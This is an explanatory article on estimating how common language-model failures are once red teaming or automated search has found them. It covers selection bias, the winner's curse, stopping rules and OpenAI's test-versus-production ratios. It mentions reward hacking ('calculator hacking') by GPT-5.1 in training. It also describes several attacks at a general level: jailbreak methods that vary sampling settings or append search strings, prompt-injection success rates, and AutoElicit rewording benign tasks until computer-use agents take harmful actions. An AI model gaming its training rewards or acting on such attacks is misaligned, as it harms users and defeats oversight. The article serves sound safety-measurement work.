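# Estimating How Common a Model Failure Is After Finding It by Search

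## What does it mean to say how common a failure is?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce outputs that their developers do not want, such as workable instructions for making a poison, a false claim to have checked a calculation, or encouragement of a user's delusion. An output is a failure if it meets a stated description of unwanted behaviour. When someone finds a failure, developers and regulators want to know how common it is, because a failure that occurs in one conversation in ten calls for a different response from one that occurs in one in ten million.

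The difficulty comes from how people notice failures. Some turn up by chance or in complaints. Testers find many others by search, which means any process, by people or programs, that picks or changes inputs because they seem likely to produce a failure. Red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, is one form of search. Usually, a tester tries inputs until one output stands out. This first noticed instance of the failure is called the index case. The tester then gathers or writes similar inputs, called the assembled set, runs the model on them, and reports the percentage that produce the failure.

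Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has released programs for finding instances of a behaviour and for measuring how common it is. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, recommend Petri for the first task and their own program, Bloom, for the second. Bloom starts from a description of the behaviour and, if the researcher has them, example transcripts. One model invents scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out. Another plays the user and continues the conversation until the behaviour appears or the turns run out, and a third scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The "elicitation rate" is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody generally knows how prevalent a given behaviour is in the models they test. An elicitation rate of 40% means that the behaviour scored 7 or more in 40% of the scenarios Bloom wrote, which doesn't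 establish how often it occurs in the conversations people actually have.

### What a rate has to specify

Red teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat this rate as an estimate of something beyond the attacks themselves. Similarly, if 65% of trial patients on a new drug and 40% on the old one are alive after three years, doctors care about the difference only because it bears on patients outside the trial. They would also reject a comparison of two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues find that red-teaming studies often make similarly mismatched comparisons because researchers have not specified which population quantity each rate estimates.

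Saying how common a failure is takes four decisions. One is the target population, meaning the inputs the rate describes, such as all conversations in one product in one month. The same model can have very different rates in different settings. For example, VentureBeat reported results from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (the safety document published with the model) on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) concludes that a harm rate also depends on how the testers elicited, sampled and scored the outputs, so it is not a property of the model.

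A failure rate also depends on whether it counts outputs, conversations or users, and the three can differ several-fold. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. The share of users is higher because a user sends many messages in a week, and one is enough to count the user. These figures describe what users wrote, not failures by the model, but the same arithmetic applies to failures. The company's figures on suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because the first counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the second also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

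Kaur found a similar ambiguity in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported four cases in which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of the prompts, but users receive individual responses, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses.

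The case definition comes next. It is the written rule for which outputs count as the failure, and it needs a grader, the person or model that applies the rule and sometimes misapplies it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's refusals. The earlier study counted an answer to any of the 160 as a success for the attacker, even though one was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues also judged that, of the ten prompts on political activities, answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be harmless in two, so a high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety.

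The last decision is how to count several attempts at the same input. A tester can count every output separately, or count the input as one failure if any of its outputs fails. This choice, discussed below, can move a rate from under 5% to over 60%.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), gives an example of a failure rate with its terms specified. The team drew user turns uniformly at random from ChatGPT conversations whose users allow the company to use their data for improving its models. They excluded temporary chats, employee and enterprise accounts, traffic from developers' software and from the coding tool Codex, and conversations with file attachments. Graders labelled only the final assistant turn, using instructions the team had fixed beforehand. In this traffic, one GPT-5.4 misbehaviour occurred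 35.2 times per 100,000. The claim is narrow, but another team with the same data could check it. Williams and colleagues contrast this design with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluations, which use real user prompts that had already induced misbehaviour.

### Three quantities

Even with all the terms settled, "how often does it fail?" can refer to three different quantities.

The narrowest measure is the per-prompt failure probability, the chance that one fixed input produces the failure when the model answers it once. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer nine times and a bad one the tenth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the elicitation probability and defines it as the expected share of failures among outputs sampled from the model for that input. It reports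 that many inputs have non-zero probabilities below 1%, including some that the model nearly always refuses, so a single output is weak evidence of an input's failure probability.

The second quantity is the rate within a described class of inputs, such as all requests for medical doses. It is the average of the per-prompt probabilities over the class, with each input weighted by how often it comes up in use. Prevalence, the third, is the same average over the whole target population. The two are connected by a simple sum. If a class makes up a share *s* of all use, then

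prevalence = *s* × (rate inside the class) + (1 − *s*) × (rate outside it).

An invented example shows how far apart the three can lie. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 belongs to a class with some feature in common. A tenth of that class, the part most like the index case, fails 32% of the time, and the other nine tenths fail 2% of the time. The class as a whole then fails at a rate of 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%. Conversations outside the class fail 0.001% of the time. In a million conversations this gives:

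| Conversations | Number | Rate of failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenth of the class most like the index case | 100 | 32% | 32 |
| The rest of the class | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Outside the class | 999,000 | 0.001% | about 10 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 0.006% | about 60 |

Prevalence is about 6 per 100,000. A tester who writes variations on the index case will tend to keep whatever made the model fail, so the resulting set falls inside the worst tenth of the class, and the model fails on 32% of it. That figure is correct for the set, but it is more than six times the rate for the class and more than 5,000 times the prevalence. The set also contains nothing like the ten failures that occur outside the class.

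The gap matters most when someone turns a rate into a number of incidents. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures as the number of queries times the estimated probability of failure. In one of its experiments, that probability is an average over 90 prompts, with 9,000 outputs per model. The formula holds if the prompts fairly represent the queries, but otherwise the expected count is off by the same factor as the probability. In the invented example, applying the 32% rate to a million conversations gives 320,000 failures, when the true expected number is 60.

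Ordinary benchmarks have a milder version of the same problem. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance across a broader population of similar questions. The second is closer to a class rate than to a prevalence, because "similar questions" are only part of what people ask.

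### One attempt or the best of many

If an input has a per-prompt failure probability *p* and a tester runs it *K* times independently, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ, which rises quickly with *K*. An input from the worst tenth of the class above, with *p* = 32%, has a 98% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. An input with *p* = 2% has a 64% chance of failing at least once in fifty runs. A study that counts an attack as successful when any attempt works is estimating this larger probability, so its result depends on both *K* and the model.

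Chouldechova and colleagues show this effect in a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The newer method, Generation Exploitation, doesn't change the harmful request but varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Its inventors reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of characters to append to the request. For the established method, they ran 500 steps of search and then took one output per request. For their own, they took eight outputs at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for judgment. A request with only a 1% chance of success on a single try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. So the two rates estimate different things, and the comparison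 doesn't show which method is better.

To find out how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 harmful requests, taking 49 outputs per request from each of the 49 settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 in almost all of them, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose markedly as the settings became more random. The researchers attribute this to the spread of the per-prompt probabilities. Greater randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. The average barely changed, but many more requests had some chance of succeeding, and a best-of-49 count includes any request that succeeds at least once.

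The study that the 160 prompts came from had compared 17 jailbreaking methods, each with about 50 tries per prompt, against a baseline of the plain prompts with one try each. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 0.31, the best method scored 0.88, and many of the others scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues then dropped the jailbreaks and sampled each plain prompt 50 times at a high randomness setting. At least one output succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The judges in the two experiments were not identical, so the results can't be ranked directly, but most of the apparent power of the jailbreaks could have come from the number of tries.

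Both counts are valid. The chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds matters to an attacker who can retry all day, and to anyone defending against that attacker. The single-attempt rate matters to an ordinary user who asks once. Readers can't safely convert one rate into the other by formula. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the later figures would be about 38% and 99%. The shortfall at a hundred attempts suggests that some targets fail early while others resist nearly every attempt, though similarity among the attempts would have a similar effect.

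### Sampling error and the rule of three

A count from a limited number of cases also carries chance error, which is usually expressed as a binomial interval. If *n* independent cases each fail with probability *p*, the observed share varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about two standard deviations on either side of the observed share give an approximate 95% confidence interval. The interval runs from about 23% to 41% with 32 failures in 100 cases, and from about 31% to 33% with 3,200 in 10,000. If the cases come from an assembled set, the extra 9,900 only make the estimate for that kind of case more precise, and the prevalence of 6 per 100,000 stays far outside the interval.

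When no failures appear, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, so testers need another method. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, while *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

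Software may give a slightly different answer. GraphPad, the maker of the statistics program Prism, notes that the program's "95%" interval has 97.5% confidence when the count is zero, because Prism still allots half of the permitted error to a lower limit that cannot go below zero. The upper limit is then about 3.7/*n*. A first failure changes the interval less than one might expect. John D. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* (2023) puts the interval after one failure in *n* trials at roughly 0.1/*n* to 4.7/*n*.

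In the invented example, a tester who drew 3,000 conversations at random would see no failures about 84% of the time. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, which is correct but about 17 times the actual prevalence. The tester would need about 50,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Both tools assume independent trials. Test sets often violate this because many of their prompts are built from a few templates and tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of cases per template and ρ measures how alike their results are. With ten prompts per template and a modest ρ of 0.1, a set of 520 prompts gives about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur counts an expert's hundred prompts as a single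 trial if the expert adapts each one to the last reply.

The other assumption is that the trials come from the population in question. Kaur calculates that if a model has no failures on AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful requests, the exact upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. That limit applies to requests like those in AdvBench. It doesn't limit the failure rate in deployment unless something links the two rates, because the model could fail on kinds of requests that users make constantly but the benchmark almost never includes.

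### What a search establishes without a rate

Searching is still useful, because one verified failure refutes the claim that a model never does something, while no number of clean results can establish it. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much red teaming as a kind of "existence proof", valuable because it finds problems that nobody had thought to look for, and they exempt it from their criticism unless someone treats it as a measurement. Kaur considers how test results bear on whether a model can produce a certain harmful output under any method of asking. If the testing procedure raises false alarms with probability ε, a reproduced failure favours "can" over "cannot" by a factor of 1/ε, or 100 for a 1% false-alarm rate. When the failure is very rare, a clean result hardly changes the odds.

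Drug regulators also separate discovering a side effect from estimating how common it is. Unprompted reports from doctors and patients can reveal a side effect that the trials missed. But *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises companies not to use the rate of such reports to estimate the side effect's frequency.

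## Why is the failure rate wrong when the cases were found by search?

In the invented example above, a tester correctly measures a 32% failure rate on an assembled set, although the prevalence is 6 per 100,000. The assembled set comes from a different population than ordinary use, which tends to raise the reported rate. The tester may also have raised it by picking out prompts that failed often by chance (the winner's curse), stopping as soon as a failure appeared, or counting the index case in the total. Tailoring cases to one model makes comparisons with other models unreliable, and missing other ways to trigger the same failure makes the estimated total too low.

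### A different population

In the example, the overstatement comes entirely from the inputs. The 32% failure rate on the assembled set is about 5,300 times the prevalence of 0.006%, and that ratio is the product of two factors. The model fails 6.4 times as often on the assembled set as on the class (32% against 5%). It fails about 833 times as often on the class as in conversations in general (5% against 0.006%), because the class makes up only one conversation in 1,000 and failures are much rarer elsewhere.

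Measuring the class's share of traffic would remove most of the factor of 833, and it doesn't require finding more failures. If the class fails 5% of the time and makes up one conversation in 1,000, it produces 5 failures per 100,000 conversations, close to the true 6. The factor of 6.4 is harder to remove, because the tester needs cases from the whole class, including the nine tenths that look less like the index case. A tester who skips that step and multiplies 32% by the class's share of traffic gets 32 per 100,000, more than five times the true rate.

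Automated search changes the population of inputs step by step. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoElicit, a program that searches for harmful actions by computer-use agents, models that operate a desktop by clicking and typing. It starts from harmless tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during the task and rewords the instruction to make that harm more likely, while keeping the request realistic and innocent. If the agent behaves safely, a model analyzes the attempt and rewrites the instruction, for up to ten rounds. On tasks in core Ubuntu applications, AutoElicit elicited harmful actions from Claude 4.5 Haiku for 72.5% of its starting instructions.

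Across the experiments, 69% to 86% of the successes needed at least one rewrite after the starting instruction had failed to cause harm. AutoElicit therefore moved most of the successful instructions towards failure, using the agent's behaviour as a guide. A user could plausibly type any of the successful instructions, but the 72.5% measures how well AutoElicit finds harm, not how often users type such instructions.

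Hand-built tests have the same problem. Williams and colleagues say current pre-release evaluations often use "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", such as prompts written or chosen because they were likely to cause failures.

### The winner's curse

Chance can make a measured failure rate too high even when all the inputs are equally likely to cause a failure. Suppose a tester writes 200 prompts, each with a 5% failure probability, and samples each one 20 times. The average prompt produces one failure. A given prompt produces three or fewer with probability 98.4%, so the probability that all 200 do so is 0.984²⁰⁰, or about 4%. In the other 96% of experiments, at least one prompt produces four or more failures, a measured rate of at least 20%.

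The same calculation gives a 40% chance that the worst-looking prompt shows at least five failures, a 6% chance of at least six and a 1% chance of at least seven. It is practically certain to show at least three. The average of a count is the sum of its chances of reaching one, two, three and so on, so the worst-looking prompt shows on average

1 + 1 + 1 + 0.96 + 0.40 + 0.06 + 0.01 ≈ 4.4 failures in 20, or 22%.

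The tester would report a prompt that fails 22% of the time. Another 20 outputs from it would contain one failure on average, the same as for any other prompt on the list. Pooling the ten worst-looking prompts only lowers the estimate to about 17%. Larger samples help more, but even with 200 outputs per prompt, the worst-looking one has a measured failure rate of about 9.7%, nearly double the true rate of 5%.

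Searching more prompts makes the problem worse, but again slowly. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) studies procedures that repeatedly choose which of several options to sample next. It cites the standard result that when *K* equally good options are each measured once with normally distributed noise, the highest measurement exceeds the true value by roughly √(2 ln *K*) standard deviations. By that formula, going from 200 prompts to 20,000 raises the excess by a little over a third.

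In practice, prompts differ, and the one with the most failures is usually worse than average. Part of its higher failure rate is therefore real, but noise still inflates the measured rate. A tester who defines the class of cases after seeing which ones failed risks the same error.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes the winner's curse among developers who try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score. Finding which candidate looked best on the search data is different from estimating how well the search procedure's choice will do on fresh data, unless there was no search. Picking the highest score makes a system look too good, and a tester who picks the highest failure rate makes it look too bad for the same reason.

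A search can also turn up patterns that don't exist. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, distinguish failure cases, which are single instances, from failure modes, which are rules that predict which inputs fail. They used language models to search other models for patterns of behaviour, such as the circumstances in which an image generator draws too many cats of one colour. The searching models reported patterns based on their own judgement, without a statistical test. The researchers then checked each reported pattern with 100 fresh queries. They estimate that about 40% to 95% of the patterns were false, depending on the search method. Reserving half of the queries to test the reported patterns statistically reduced the false share to around 10%, their target, but also reduced the number of true patterns found by 36% on average.

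### Noise in the outputs and selection of the inputs

A tester who suspects the winner's curse can run the same prompts again. The new outputs played no part in choosing the prompts, so they give an unbiased estimate of how often those prompts fail. With enough new outputs, the estimate in the example will fall from 22% to 5%.

The noise can be large when a search keeps any input that produces one failure. AutoElicit stops rewriting an instruction as soon as a run causes harm, so each success in the search rests on a single run. Suppose a hypothetical search of this kind yields 150 instructions, each of which caused harm in its only run, for a rate of 100%. The tester then runs each instruction five more times, and harm occurs in 60% of the new runs.

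Suppose also that 132 of the 150 instructions, or 88%, cause harm again at least once. If every instruction had the same 60% chance of causing harm, about 99% would have done so. The chances must therefore vary a good deal from one instruction to the next. Some of the 18 that never cause harm again may be rare failures that the search happened to catch, and others may be grader errors. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the general point that finding an input that elicits a failure doesn't by itself establish how often the model fails.

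Running the same instructions again would make the 60% more precise by averaging out noise in the outputs, but it could not give the rate at which agents harm ordinary users, because the search selected those instructions.

New prompts are an improvement only if they come from a better source than the old ones. Madras and colleagues used new queries, but these came from the same kind of prompt generator as the search. They acknowledge that a pattern may not hold for prompts generated in a different way.

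Noise can also make a rate look too low. To show that its rewording caused the harms, AutoElicit ran each original task five times and, for the main results on Haiku and on OpenAI's agent Operator, kept only tasks with no harm in any run. A task that causes harm 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing this check. The "0% baseline harm rate" of the remaining tasks is the winner's curse in reverse, since they were chosen for showing no harm in those runs.

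### Stopping at a failure

Testers often stop once they have what they were looking for. Suppose that each prompt in a sequence fails independently with probability *p*, and that a tester stops at the first failure, on prompt number *n*, and reports a rate of 1/*n*. The chance of stopping at exactly *n* is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying this by 1/*n* and adding up over all *n* gives the average report:

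E[1/*N*] = −*p* ln *p* / (1 − *p*).

Shin and colleagues use this case to introduce the bias from stopping. For a true rate of 1%, the average report is 4.65%, or about 4.7 times the true rate. Most of the excess comes from the few searches that find a failure early. Fewer than one search in ten finds a failure within ten prompts, but those searches contribute about three fifths of the average. The median search takes 69 prompts and reports 1.4%, which is much closer to the true rate. The average overstatement grows as the failure gets rarer, reaching about 9.2 times the true rate when that rate is 1 in 10,000.

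Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, gave a remedy. The tester decides on a number *r* in advance and continues until the *r*-th failure, which arrives on trial *n*. The obvious estimate, *r*/*n*, is too high: by a factor of about 1.9 for *r* = 2 and a true rate of 1%, and by about a quarter for *r* = 5. Haldane proved that

(*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1)

is unbiased, which means that it equals the true rate on average. Intuitively, the last trial had to be a failure, because otherwise the tester would have gone on, so it carries no information about the rate. Leaving it out removes one failure and one trial. If the fifth failure arrives on trial 400, Haldane's estimate is 4/399, or 1.00%, where the obvious one is 1.25%. His approximate variance gives a standard error of about 0.56 percentage points, so five failures still leave a lot of uncertainty.

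When *r* = 1, the only failure is the one that ended the search. The tester leaves it out, so no failures remain and the estimate is zero however long the search took. The exception is a failure on the first trial, where the formula gives 0/0. Counting that case as 100% makes the rule unbiased, but the individual estimates are still useless. If the true rate is 1%, the tester would report 100% in one search out of a hundred and 0% in the other 99.

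The method works well with more failures. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2010) shows how many failures a given precision requires. With a slightly different formula from Haldane's, stopping at the tenth failure gives 95% confidence that the estimate is within a factor of 1.88 of the true rate, however small that rate is. But a low rate requires many trials. The average is *r*/*p*, so ten failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000 take about 100,000 trials. The review *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) covers this approach, known as inverse binomial sampling, for estimating rare-event probabilities in simulations.

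All of this assumes that the failure probability stays the same from one trial to the next. When a red teamer learns from each refusal and writes a better prompt, later trials are more likely to produce the failure, and there is no single *p* to estimate. Haldane's formula also doesn't correct for where the prompts came from, so if they all resemble the index case, it gives an unbiased rate only for prompts of that kind.

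Some search programs make the failure rate look too low instead, because they take more outputs from promising prompts and drop the rest. Suppose a prompt has a true failure probability of 20%, and a program samples it once and takes nine more outputs only if the first is a failure. The program records 0% for the prompt 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it takes all ten outputs, which contain 2.8 failures on average, or 28%. The average recorded rate is therefore 0.2 × 28% = 5.6%, far below the true 20%. The bias arises because the later outputs usually lower the rate after an initial failure, but the program never takes the outputs that could raise a recorded 0%.

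Shin and colleagues prove in general that sampling more from the options that have done well biases the estimate for each option down, provided that neither the option being estimated nor the stopping time depends on the results. They also prove that stopping when the results are good, or picking out the best option afterwards, biases the estimate up. A search that does all three can bias the estimate in either direction, so a reader can't correct it with a standard discount.

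### Counting the index case

An index case is a failure by definition, so including it adds one to both the failures and the total. This inflates the failure rate most in small sets. Suppose a tester draws 20 new cases from a class that fails 5% of the time. On average, one of them fails, which matches the true rate. Including the index case makes it two failures in 21, or 9.5%, nearly double the true rate. With 200 new cases, it would be 11 in 201, or 5.5%.

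If none of the 20 new cases fails, a tester who counts the index case still reports a failure rate of 4.8% (1 of 21), even though the only failure is the case that started the inquiry. In the example of the 150 instructions, adding back each instruction's original harmful run would raise the harm rate from 60% to about 67%.

Haldane's correction removes the index case, a guaranteed failure, for the same reason. This is easy when there is only one index case and it is known, but harder when each discovery leads the tester to the next, as discussed below. If the tester wrote the other cases to resemble the index case, they still come from the wrong population after it is removed.

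### Cases tailored to one model

When a tester uses one model to find the cases and then compares several models on them, the comparison is unfair to the model used in the search. Suppose models A and B each fail on 50 of the same 1,000 prompts, and both fail on 20 of them. A tester collects the 50 prompts on which A fails and runs B on them. The failure rate on those prompts is 100% for A and 40% for B, although each model fails on 5% of the full 1,000. If the tester had collected B's failures instead, the rates would be 40% for A and 100% for B.

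Chouldechova and colleagues therefore define an attack success rate partly by whether the attacker built the attacks on the target model or transferred them from another one. This matters in AutoElicit, which took 117 harmful instructions that people had verified, 50 from searches on Claude 4.5 Haiku and 67 from searches on Claude 4.5 Opus, and ran each three times on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions caused harm at least once. This is good evidence that the weaknesses transfer, but it isn't evidence that the other agents are safer than Haiku and Opus, because every instruction was selected for making one of those two fail.

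Even the comparison among the seven agents depends on which model was used to find the instructions. On the instructions found with Haiku, the open agent EvoCUA-8B caused harm in 20% of cases and OpenCUA-7B in 42%, so EvoCUA-8B looks about twice as safe. On the instructions found with Opus, both caused harm in 50.7% of cases.

Researchers met this problem earlier, when they made benchmarks harder by removing the questions that a chosen model answered easily. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language-understanding datasets against each of 18 models. Stronger filtering models produced harder sets. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering against the strongest model. The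 ranking of the models changed with the choice of filtering model, and a model scored much lower when the filtering used the same base model. The filtered sets also contained an unusual number of questions on which human annotators disagreed, so selecting for failures also selects for cases where the grading is doubtful.

Recent benchmarks still drop candidate questions that enough models in a panel answer correctly, according to *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026). How filtering affects the scores of the models used for it depends on which questions are kept. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety for Japanese language models, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused. This could make those families look safer than others. To check for this, the paper compares 15 models from the five families with three models from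 outside them on 2,345 questions.

A set of prompts tailored to an old model can also mislead developers about its successor. Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which come from past misbehaviour, to predict whether each type of misbehaviour would become more or less common in the next model. For types whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Predictions made by running the new model on a random sample of earlier conversations were right for 92% of the same types. Tailoring is a plausible part of the explanation, though the Challenging Prompts also differ from ordinary use in other ways.

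### Failures the search never reached

The biases described so far mostly make a failure look too common. A search can also make it look too rare, because it finds only the ways of triggering the failure that a person or program tried.

In the invented example, suppose the tester avoids every earlier mistake and learns that conversations like those in the assembled set make up exactly one in 10,000 of all use. Multiplying that share by the set's 32% failure rate gives 3.2 per 100,000, about half of the true prevalence of 6, because the calculation leaves out the 18 expected failures in the rest of the class and the ten outside it. The same set can therefore give a rate thousands of times too high if used unadjusted, and a total that is too low even after a correct adjustment for how common its cases are.

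A careful design can produce such gaps for good reasons. AutoElicit begins with 66 tasks, and the model that proposes possible harms works from templates of common ones, so harms unlike the templates are less likely to come up. AutoElicit also removes tasks that caused harm in their original wording, so that the remaining harms can be attributed to the rewording. For Haiku, this removed eight of the 66 tasks. The filter suits a study of what rewording can do, but it would bias an estimate of prevalence downwards, because tasks that cause harm as originally worded are the kind that produce failures in ordinary use.

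Changes in the model can also create new ways to fail. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 introduced a form of reward hacking (earning credit in training without doing the task as intended) that the company calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues show that an audit of simulated ordinary conversations would have revealed it before release. A set of prompts built around earlier kinds of reward hacking might not elicit it, so the measured rate of reward hacking could fall while the true rate rose.

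If a set contains too many prompts of one kind, a tester who knows how common that kind is can correct for this by giving each of them less weight. Weighting can't correct for a kind that is missing entirely, because the set has no cases of that kind to weight. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* makes this argument about datasets with fixed rules for what they include. When cases are excluded, the size of the error depends on how they differ from the rest, which can't be determined from the dataset alone.

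### When the bias vanishes

A short formula covers the selection of inputs. Give each input in the target population a weight *w*, equal to its chance of entering the test set divided by the average chance. An input that is twice as likely to enter as the average one has a weight of 2. Let *p* be its per-prompt failure probability. Then

expected failure rate on the set − prevalence = Cov(*w*, *p*),

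where the covariance, taken over the target population, measures how far inputs with high weights also tend to have high failure probabilities. In the invented example, the worst tenth of the class makes up one ten-thousandth of all use, so its inputs have a weight of 10,000 and all others have a weight of zero.

The bias is zero when the covariance is zero. This happens when the tester draws inputs at random, because every weight is then 1. It also happens when every input is equally likely to fail, or when the tester chooses inputs by a feature unrelated to failure. A good red teamer favors inputs that are likely to fail, which makes the covariance large, so the raw success rate overestimates prevalence more as the search improves.

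Random drawing doesn't remove the other causes. Suppose a company's 200 products each have a true failure rate of 5%, and an auditor draws 20 conversations at random from each one. Each product's estimate is unbiased at this point. But if the auditor then reports only the product with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 22%, as it did for the 200 prompts. To avoid this, the auditor has to decide which products to report, how many conversations to draw and what counts as a failure before seeing the results, or measure the chosen product again on fresh data.

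## How large is the error in published examples?

Measuring the error requires failure rates from both the assembled set and ordinary use, and developers rarely publish the two together. OpenAI has published them for nine kinds of disallowed content in four of its models. The rate on the assembled set is usually hundreds of times the rate in ordinary use, but the ratio varies too much to correct for by dividing by a fixed number.

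### Two rates for the same failures

Williams and colleagues report each model's failure rate both on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real user prompts that had already led models to misbehave, and in ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.1 produced disallowed hateful content on 15.9% of the hate prompts but in only 38.0 of every 100,000 production responses, so the test rate is about 420 times the production rate. For graphic violence, the rates are 14.5% and 11.3 per 100,000, a ratio of about 1,280. For sexual content, they are 6.6% and 53.0 per 100,000, a ratio of about 125.

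Williams and colleagues publish the rates but not the ratios. The ratios below come from dividing their rounded figures, so they are approximate.

| Test rate ÷ production rate | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1,026 | 418 | 118 | 146 |
| Harassment | 753 | 418 | 339 | 331 |
| Violence | 1,182 | 1,283 | 798 | 1,234 |
| Sexual content | 78 | 125 | 44 | 61 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 375 | 926 | 125 | 276 |
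| Self-harm | 911 | 1,309 | 940 | 351 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 51 | 208 | 84 | 182 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 368 | 691 | 583 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out the zeros, the ratios run from 44 to about 1,300, with a median of about 370.

The two rates have different units, since one is a share of test prompts and the other is a share of assistant turns in one slice of ChatGPT traffic. Production also has safeguards outside the model, which may block some responses that would count as failures in a test, but they probably explain little of the gap. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model answer a broad sample of recent conversations without those safeguards. It estimated that 0.056% of turns would violate the harassment policy, while the model failed on 17.8% of the harassment prompts in the challenging set. The ratio is about 320, close to the 331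 for GPT-5.4.

OpenAI built the challenging set for stress-testing because its models had come close to perfect scores on an older set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The ratios therefore measure how far off a reader would be if they treated the set's error rates as production rates. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 made that mistake easier by calling the set more challenging but also "representative of production data". Read literally, that would mean more than a tenth of GPT-5's responses contained hateful content, when the production rate was about one in 8,800.

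### Why a fixed correction fails

A tester can't reliably correct a test rate by dividing it by an earlier model's ratio, because the ratio varies between models. For hate, it was 1,026, 418, 118 and 146 in four successive models. Dividing GPT-5.4's test rate of 5.7% by GPT-5's ratio of 1,026 would give 5.6 failures per 100,000 responses, a seventh of the actual 39.0.

The test rates even put one model's failures in the wrong order, which would mislead a developer trying to decide which failure affected more users. GPT-5.4 failed 2.5 times as often on the violence prompts as on the sexual-content prompts, but in production sexual-content failures were eight times as common as violence failures.

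Part of the instability comes from the test scores. The GPT-5.5 card includes new scores for older models, and some differ greatly from those Williams and colleagues used. GPT-5.2's failure rate on hate is 7.3% instead of 2.1%, which raises the ratio from 118 to 410. GPT-5.1's rate on non-violent wrongdoing is 1.0% instead of 16.3%, which lowers the ratio from 691 to 42. OpenAI notes that it tests the latest versions of older models and that the evaluations vary somewhat.

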